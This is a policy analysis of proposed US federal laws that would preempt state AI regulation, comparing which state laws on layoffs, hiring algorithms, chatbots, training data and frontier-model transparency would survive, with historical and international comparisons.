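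The word "new" makes it unclear what would happen to the three existing state frontier laws. If it means duties that states create after the Act passes, California could keep enforcing SB 53. If it means duties beyond those in the Act, much of SB 53 might also survive, because the Act would impose similar duties. The sponsors appear to intend neither reading, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a court would start with the text and might not follow a summary that contradicts it. Ball's 2025 draft has the same ambiguity.

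In some respects the bill would require more of developers than any state does. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 sets no such minimum. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate, that is, whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A company that ignored the order could owe $10 million a day.

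But the ban on state rules covers more companies than the federal duties do. Two hypothetical companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations show how the thresholds differ.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $600 million | $40 million |
| Revenue over three years | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| Spending on AI development over three years | $900 million | $3 billion |
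| Must it publish a safety framework under SB 53? | Yes, because its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| Must it publish one under the FRONTIER Act? | No, because it spent less than $1 billion | Yes |

The Act would cover Company B, which California's law does not. Company A would still have to report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model, but it would no longer have to publish a framework. California could not require one if the Act displaced SB 53. The federal duties would not apply to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but section 9(b) would still stop states from writing new transparency rules for it, because that section covers developers of any AI model. The Commerce official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

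### Which state laws would survive?

The table applies the proposals to six state laws. The moratorium entries are based on the version the House passed. The entries for the White House framework are the least certain because Congress would still have to turn it into a statute.

| State law | Moratorium | White House framework | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
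| Layoff notice (California SB 951) | Unclear: it regulates layoffs, but asks about AI | Unclear: a general notice law with added questions about AI | Survives: it does not regulate model development | Survives: its duties fall on employers |
| Hiring algorithms (Colorado SB 26-189) | Displaced: it regulates automated decisions | Unclear: it singles out automated systems, but the burden may not be "undue" | Unclear: employers' notices look safe, vendors' disclosures do not | Survives: it does not concern catastrophic risk |
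| Companion chatbots (California SB 243) | Displaced: it regulates AI systems | Unclear: it protects children, but applies only to chatbots | Unclear: it regulates a product in use, but may require retraining | Survives, though any duty to report incidents involving adults is open to challenge |
| Training-data disclosure (California AB 2013) | Displaced: it regulates AI developers | Displaced: it regulates development | Displaced for three years | Survives: it does not concern catastrophic risk |
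| Frontier transparency (California SB 53) | Displaced: it regulates AI models | Displaced: it regulates development | Displaced for three years, at least in part | Unclear: the sponsors want to displace it, but the text bars only "new" duties |
| General fraud law | Survives | Survives, but not against developers for other people's fraud | Survives | Survives |

The effect on California's training-data law, AB 2013, depends on which federal bill is being discussed. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, confirms that the June draft would displace AB 2013, along with part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so it would not normally cover a list of the copyrighted books in a training set.

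The June draft would also have added AI to federal layoff notices. Employers would have had to estimate the percentage of job losses caused by AI and describe any retraining they had offered beforehand, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. SB 951 requires neither. The FRONTIER Act has no layoff provision, so it would leave layoff notices to the states and the existing federal notice law.

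### When a rule on use changes the model

As Ball and Rozenshtein conceded, a rule on chatbot use can force the chatbot's developer to retrain the model. The June draft is unclear about whether such a rule would remain in force.

Bullock expects judges to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, but courts have taken this approach to similar wording. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law prevented states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court rejected California's argument that it was regulating only sales, because the ban effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated. Bullock argues that a state likewise could not avoid the Great American AI Act by presenting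 a rule on training as a rule on chatbots.

Suppose a state forbids companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. One company complies by adding a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The filter is part of the product, so the law looks like a rule on deployment. Another company finds that its filter misses too many dangerous answers and has to retrain the model, so for that company the same law looks like a rule on development. Whether the law survived could depend on which safety technique worked. Bullock puts Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws in this uncertain category.

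Trahan told Hendrix that the draft preserved state authority over the design of AI systems, as distinct from models. That supports a state requirement that can be met with a filter or an age check, but not one that can be met only by retraining the model.

The draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting model. An employer that fine-tuned a general model to rank its own job applicants would be a developer. If a state required the employer to test the model for bias before using it, the employer could argue that the state was regulating development.

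Trahan's office says that the June draft would "federalize" SB 53, but some of SB 53's duties concern events after release, such as a model causing a disaster. A state could argue that the draft's exception for activities after deployment leaves those duties in force.

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this trouble because a state rule on self-harm or hiring bias is not a rule on catastrophic-risk transparency, even if it affects the model. But one passage could cause difficulty, because it preserves state rules on use only if they impose no substantive duties on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". This condition should not affect rules outside the three subjects listed in section 9(b), since that section bars only rules on those subjects. A developer might still argue that the condition shows Congress intended to bar other rules too. A sentence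 saying that section 9 displaces no state rules outside the three subjects would settle the point.

### When a law is written for AI

All four proposals exempt generally applicable laws from preemption, but according to Just Security, that phrase has no settled meaning in preemption statutes. For example, a law requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias enforces a general ban on discrimination, but its text applies only to software. The White House framework does not specify whether a law's purpose or its text determines if it is generally applicable.

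Illinois could run into this problem. Its Human Rights Act has long prohibited discrimination in hiring, and since January 2026 it has also expressly prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way. The old prohibition is plainly general, but the new language, which Illinois added to make its law clearer, might not be. A state that amends a general law to explain how it applies to AI could therefore lose the amendment.

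Just Security gives two examples of what general laws may miss. Businesses can legally set their own prices, but if competitors give their data to the same pricing algorithm, it can coordinate their prices faster than antitrust law was designed to handle. People can legally offer each other emotional support, but a chatbot that imitates a therapist can make users dependent on it. The framework would restrict state rules on using AI for things that are legal without it, which would make it harder for states to respond to either problem.

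Just Security also accuses AI companies of telling legislators that existing law already covers AI, then telling judges that it does not. In the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, developers argue that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not apply, and that they owe users no duty of care under negligence law. These arguments do not always work, and in 2025 a Florida judge let product claims against Character Technologies proceed. But if courts accepted them, the White House framework might prevent a state from filling the gap with a law written for chatbots.

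Without the exception for general laws, a federal AI law could give companies immunity from fraud or discrimination claims whenever they used software. Congress could keep the exception and add that a state law does not lose protection merely because it explains how a general duty applies to AI. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than the framework does, because it protects state regulation of AI users through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law.

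### Amend the Great American AI Act or reject it?

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), called the June draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. He urged Congress to fix it rather than abandon it, mainly because he thinks states cannot fully handle frontier AI safety on their own.

He argues that AI may threaten national security within ten years, perhaps within two. If it does, the country will need technically demanding regulation that only the federal government has the resources and authority to provide. Expertise takes years to build, so the work has to start before a crisis. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared with its current $15 million.

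Federal rule-making could also make audits more useful. Illinois requires auditors to follow accepted standards, but its law gives no agency express power to write them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Under the draft, a federal agency would license auditors and could revoke a licence for poor work. Federal officials could also set a minimum quality for published frameworks. Bullock says xAI currently complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" one.

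The draft's main drawback is that it would block state laws. Bullock expects it to override the frontier laws, Colorado's new law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules, and parts of a Texas law that bans developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He worries even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI will be more capable. He would consider the draft a reasonable trade if it overrode only the three frontier laws. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and a clear penalty for developers that ignore an auditor's findings.

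Bullock argues for acting soon partly because of the export-control directive of June 2026, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from the public. Officials improvised with powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and he expects them to do the same in the next crisis unless Congress passes a law. But his argument depends on the Commerce Department using the new powers it would get well, and he notes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

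The FRONTIER Act meets some of his objections. It limits preemption to subjects that the federal rules also cover, and its emergency orders would give the government a defined procedure with hearings and judicial review. However, it leaves out the June draft's whistleblower section. He also fears that Congress will lock in rules suited to 2026 and then fail to update them, and the Act increases that risk because it has no expiry date.

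### Why unions and consumer groups object

Labour and consumer organisations opposed the June draft within days. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, said that "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also criticised the draft's preemption clause. The trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft.

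Shuler opposed preempting state authority over the "development and implementation" of AI. The draft would have left implementation to the states, so they could still have required a human to review a dismissal or limited electronic monitoring at work. The unions' objection is stronger if development and implementation cannot be separated in practice.

*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that states cannot stop AI from suppressing wages or rejecting disabled applicants by regulating only the businesses that use it, because a business cannot fix a rented model that does these things. A state could ban employers from using AI, but ARI considers such a blunt measure unlikely.

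ARI goes too far when it says that only developers can make a model safer. Deployers can filter the model's answers, limit what staff use it for, or buy a different one. Those measures help with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice but do much less for a hiring tool with biased rankings, because the employer may not know which rankings are wrong.

ARI's point about evidence is harder to answer. Records of how a developer trained a model may be the only proof that it discriminates. The draft would have preserved discrimination lawsuits, and a court can order a developer to hand over its records. But a state might have lost the power to make developers keep those records, so the ones a victim needs could be missing.

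Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the draft, took the opposing view in a statement published with the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), arguing that fifty different state laws would help China and do little for consumers. That is a better argument for common rules on frontier models than for stopping states from regulating hiring tools, where the objectors have most to lose. The FRONTIER Act does not address hiring tools, so ARI's points about workers and civil rights mostly do not apply to it, but ARI's objection that Congress would turn a minimum standard into a maximum still does.

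### Trahan's revision and the problem of comparing laws

Trahan's November revision responds to that last objection. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

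Reports of Trahan's plan do not say who would decide which state laws are stricter. The decision is easy when two laws differ in only one respect. If the federal law kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter. The decision is harder when each law is stricter in a different way, as when New York has the shorter deadline but the smaller penalty. A developer that filed a report ten days late could owe $10 million at the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day. In New York, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, if the state treats the delay as a single violation.

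If a judge compared the laws clause by clause, New York could keep its deadline, and developers would face the strictest version of each rule. If the judge compared whole laws, New York might lose its deadline because its penalties were lower. Stricter rules may not be more protective. For example, a state could require developers to publish every detail of their safeguards, but that might help attackers get around the safeguards.

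Congress could leave the comparison to the courts, as it would if the bill said nothing. Developers would raise the question when a state tried to enforce its law, and judges in different parts of the country might disagree for years. Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide in advance. That would be quicker, but the current administration opposes most state regulation of AI and might find few state laws strict enough to keep. Or Congress could let a state law stand unless a developer proves that it weakens the federal protection. This would best suit the purpose of a floor, though companies would get less of the uniformity they want.

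### What the November elections change

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. They will choose which bills reach a vote, so a broad moratorium has little chance. Republicans put the 2025 moratorium in a budget bill partly because such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, which they will no longer have.

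Democrats cannot easily pass a federal floor alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

They also disagree among themselves. Two other Democrats co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, but the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it could take work away from their committees. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new members take office in early January,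 the bill will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it.

The state elections may matter sooner. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and gained attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those attorneys general can already use state law against AI companies. If Congress passed either of Trahan's bills, they could also request the federal safety reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

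## How have earlier technologies and other federations divided the work?

Each of the federal proposals would draw the boundary between state and federal AI law in one statute. Congress rarely did this for earlier technologies. It moved the boundary for electricity, aviation and nuclear power several times, usually after a court ruling, a series of accidents or a change in the market. The European Union set its boundary for AI in a single law in 2024 and revised it two years later.

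### Electricity

In the 1880s, power stations supplied direct current to customers within a few miles, so city governments regulated them. Alternating current later let companies build larger, cheaper plants and send power much farther. States began to take over regulation from the cities in 1907, as Bullock recounts.

State regulation failed when electricity was sold across state lines. Rhode Island had raised the price that a company in Providence charged a utility in Massachusetts, and in 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that this was a direct burden on interstate commerce. Massachusetts had no authority over the seller, so neither state could regulate the price. Congress closed the gap in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States kept authority over retail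 sales to homes and businesses. States and cities also license electricians, decide how deep companies must bury power lines, and punish people who steal electricity.

Even the simple boundary between state and federal authority over electricity has led to litigation. Maryland wanted a new power plant, so it guaranteed the developer a price different from the one the plant would earn in the federally regulated wholesale market. States are responsible for securing their local supply, but in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the scheme because it interfered with a wholesale price. Courts could strike down state rules on chatbots on similar grounds if Congress took over the regulation of model development.

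### Aviation

In 1958, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which were flying under separate rules (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). In 1978, the Airline Deregulation Act reduced federal control of the industry and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", so that states could not bring back the controls Congress had removed.

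The 1978 act is the best precedent for anyone who wants less federal and state regulation of AI, because Congress displaced state law without replacing it with new federal rules. But governments had regulated air travel for decades by then, and Congress knew which rules it wanted to end. States kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and the duties of airport security staff. Bullock points out that an equivalent of the 2025 AI moratorium would have blocked almost every state law on airplanes, which nobody would have considered in 1978.

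The three words cover more than they seem to. When state attorneys general tried to use their consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements, the Supreme Court ruled in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that they could not, because the advertisements related to rates. An older savings clause in federal aviation law did not change that result. A short list of subjects can therefore displace much general state law unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

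Airport noise shows why an early division would have been hard to get right. It affects both interstate travel and the people who live under the flight path. Legislators could not have assigned responsibility for it soon after the first flights, because jets and modern airports did not yet exist. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on night-time jet take-offs by five votes to four, but did not decide whether a city could set such limits at an airport it owned.

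### Nuclear power

Authority over nuclear power instead began at the federal level, because the federal government had developed the technology during the Second World War. A 1946 law made reactors and their fuel a federal monopoly. Congress let private companies build plants under federal licence in 1954, and in 1959 it allowed states to take over regulating some less hazardous radioactive materials.

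The first nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to promote nuclear power as well as police it. After a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966, safety concerns led Congress to create the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant and runs an emergency response programme, which most state agencies could not match. They also warn that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck, and note that critics accuse the NRC of slowing innovation more than safety requires. Companies that support preemption because they expect lighter regulation may therefore not get it.

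States may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants or block a plant because of it, but they have kept considerable power over the industry and can block new plants for economic reasons. A California law barred new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California's stated reason was economic. The state argued that without a disposal site, a plant might have to close early and leave customers with the cost.

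A year later, the Court considered the case of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker in Oklahoma who had been contaminated with plutonium. A jury had awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages under state law. The Court held, five to four, that federal safety regulation did not rule out such damages. The federal government set the safety standards, and state law dealt with the harm to one worker. The Great American AI Act would have combined federal rules and state negligence claims in much the same way.

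### Can Congress learn by experience with AI?

Bullock concludes from this history that the United States should divide authority over AI gradually. States would regulate, and Congress, agencies and courts would learn which state laws worked and which obstructed interstate trade. Congress would then displace fairly narrow categories of state law, but only after deciding what federal policy should be in those areas. For example, if Congress required frontier developers to protect whistleblowers, it could displace state whistleblower laws for AI but would have no reason to displace state laws on self-driving cars.

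Bullock overstates the case in arguing that the country has never allocated authority over an important new technology in any other way. Nuclear power began under complete federal control. Congress passed Section 230, the liability shield for websites, in 1996, when the web was about five years old, mainly in reaction to one New York court ruling from the year before. Neither exception is a good model for a broad moratorium, though, because the nuclear monopoly came with an elaborate federal regime and Section 230 dealt with one kind of liability.

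Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act after state laws have started to conflict but before they have become entrenched. When California set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when states such as New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California apply for a waiver, so the industry had to meet two standards at most.

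Frontier AI has followed a similar course. When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, no state had a frontier law in force, and they thought sweeping preemption was probably unnecessary. Three states now have differing frontier laws, and OpenAI wants a national one. By their test, the case for federal rules has become stronger for frontier AI but not for hiring. Colorado, their best candidate for an outlier that might impose its policy on everyone, has since scaled back its act.

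One objection is that AI is developing too quickly for legislators to take as long as they did with electricity, when about half a century passed between the first electrically lit homes and the Federal Power Act. Bullock agrees that AI is developing quickly, but he sees this as a reason to prefer short periods of preemption. ChatGPT did not exist three years before he wrote, so legislators who divided authority over AI for the next ten years would be guessing about products nobody had seen. He also concedes that early state rules can lock an industry into bad habits, and that a polarised Congress may find it harder to pass a series of narrow laws than it did in the twentieth century.

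Congress can still move quickly when an industry wants it to. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. But Congress had two years' warning, and most experts already agreed that the food posed no additional risk, while there is no such agreement about frontier models.

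Bullock's answer is a good argument against a long moratorium, but it is weaker against the worry that a disaster could come before regulators learn how to prevent it. Regulators learned a great deal from air crashes and reactor accidents, which the country could survive, but an engineered pandemic would be far worse. Trial and error therefore suits layoff notices and hiring rules better than catastrophic risk. This is a reason to regulate frontier models early, at whichever level of government can pass a law. Bullock's 2026 appeal for federal frontier rules before a crisis is consistent with this view.

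### How the European Union divides supervision

The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison for the US because it covers a single market and assigns each task to either a central or a national authority. But the EU's member states are sovereign countries, with armies, intelligence services and far more money than most US states.

The Act sets largely the same rules everywhere and mainly divides the work of supervising them. The United States did this too when Congress standardised nutrition labels and let states enforce the federal rules but not change them.

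*Article 88* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to supervise companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Commission does this through its AI Office. The aim is to make the best use of expertise at EU level, according to *Recital 162* (European Commission). The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

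The companies with the most advanced models have extra duties because of systemic risk, which Article 3(65) of the Act defines by three conditions:

- the risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models;
- it has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
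- it can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models and use them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models. Commission guidance lists loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons as examples of systemic risks, and the Act's *Recital 110* adds disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

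This definition covers the disasters in SB 53 but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It can also cover harm to individuals if a model causes it widely enough. A general-purpose model that ranked women lower in thousands of companies' products might pose a systemic risk, while one employer's biased spreadsheet would not. Developers must assess systemic risks and also reduce the ones they find, which SB 53 does not require.

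National authorities supervise most AI in use. The European Commission's *Article 74* generally assigns oversight of banks' AI systems to financial regulators, and oversight of police and border agencies' systems to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. National authorities can see the training data of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and can see the source code if other tests prove insufficient. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

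### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved more of this work to the EU level. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over many systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Article 75* leaves some systems with national authorities, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and many regulated products.

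The table applies the new rules to four invented systems.

| System | Model | Company that built the system | Business that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's hiring tool, built on its own model and used by a Spanish bakery chain | AI Office | AI Office | Spanish authority |
| A start-up's hiring tool, built on that developer's model and used by the same chain | AI Office | National authority | Spanish authority |
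| A developer's safety system for power grids, built on its own model and used by a Spanish utility | AI Office | National authority | Spanish authority |
| A chatbot inside a very large social network, built and run by the network's owner on its own model | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |

The two hiring tools could harm the same applicant in the same way, but different authorities would supervise the companies that built them. The EU divides supervision mainly by who made the system and the model, and hardly at all by whether the harm is individual or systemic.

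Experience prompted the change, as Bullock's theory would predict. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. National authorities that suspect a violation within the AI Office's remit can ask the Office to investigate, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EU therefore offers a detailed design for dividing the work, but there is little evidence yet of how well it protects people.

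Article 2(11) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers' rights better than the Act does when employers use AI. It also lets them encourage collective agreements that do so. Spain could therefore require employers to consult staff before introducing scheduling software. It would have more difficulty requiring vendors to build a special version of the software for Spain, because the Act sets common product rules.

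The EU differs most from the United States on security. According to the European Commission, the Act does not cover AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Yet the Commission supervises what private developers do to stop their models from helping people build weapons. Europe thus leaves defence to the member states and regulates frontier developers at EU level, while in the United States defence is federal and the only laws written specifically for frontier developers come from states.

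### Ontario and New South Wales

Canada's provinces and Australia's states are closer equivalents of US states. Both countries have subnational laws on AI at work.

Since 1 January 2026, Ontario has required employers with 25 or more employees to say in a public job advertisement if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants, though one sentence is enough. The Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings* explains that employers need not describe the system, but they remain responsible if a recruitment firm uses AI on their behalf. Fines for companies can reach C$100,000 for a first conviction and C$500,000 for a third.

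A job applicant in Ontario learns less than one in Colorado, who will also be entitled to an explanation if rejected. Ontario also cannot apply its rule to banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, because they come under federal labour law, and it has exempted its own government.

New South Wales has treated AI as a matter of workplace safety. A law that received assent on 18 February 2026 amends the state's general safety act to say that an employer's duty of care extends to "digital work systems", meaning algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. Employers must also ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work does not put workers at risk. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version the lower house passed, required employers to consider excessive workloads, unreasonable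 performance targets, intrusive surveillance and unlawful discrimination.

In New South Wales, an employer whose software sets an impossible pace for a warehouse worker would have to manage the risk, as it would with a dangerous machine. The worker would not have to prove how the algorithm works. Union officials with entry permits who suspected a violation could also require help to inspect the system, after giving at least 48 hours' notice. But the main duties had not taken effect by June 2026. The state must first publish guidelines on inspections, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*.

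The New South Wales law also allows for possible national rules. Australia's governments develop model safety laws together, and each state decides whether to enact them. If the model laws come to cover substantially the same ground as the New South Wales provisions, the state's minister must review those provisions and consider whether the national version would protect workers better. In October 2026 a review of the model laws called for a national strategy on AI at work, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). This method lets a state go first without forcing its rules on others, but it produces uniformity only if the other states agree, and Victoria has never adopted the model laws.

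National governments lead on security in both Canada and Australia. Canada's constitution gives defence to the federal Parliament, and the federal government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024. Australia's national government controls defence and announced its own AI safety institute in 2025. Australian federal law also requires critical infrastructure owners to report cyberattacks, while in the US, state utility regulators impose some of these requirements. Canadian provinces and Australian states run most hospitals and emergency services, so they would deal with much of the damage from an attack.

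### Where AI differs

Central governments have usually taken charge of whatever serves the whole market or needs scarce expertise, such as wholesale power, air routes, reactor safety and general-purpose models. Local governments have kept more control over homes, land and workplaces. That pattern supports national rules for frontier developers and state rules for employers. It gives little support for dividing the work by individual and systemic harm, because regulators often have to deal with both at the same power plant or company.

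Responsibility for AI is harder to divide at the point of sale than responsibility for electricity, which has separate prices and contracts for wholesale and household sales. A single AI company may train a model, build a chatbot on it and serve the customer directly. In most such cases, the EU gives one office authority over both the model and the product. The American proposals instead rely on courts to decide which stage or subject a state law regulates.

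States also have less physical control over AI than over nuclear power. California could keep new reactors off its land, but if it refuses permission for a data centre, the developer can train the same model in Texas and sell it to Californians.

A federal agency was already licensing and inspecting reactors when courts found that federal law displaced state rules on reactor safety, but federal testing of frontier AI models is still voluntary. If Congress blocked state laws on frontier models before giving any agency the power to require tests or reports, nobody could enforce those requirements while the agency hired staff and wrote rules.
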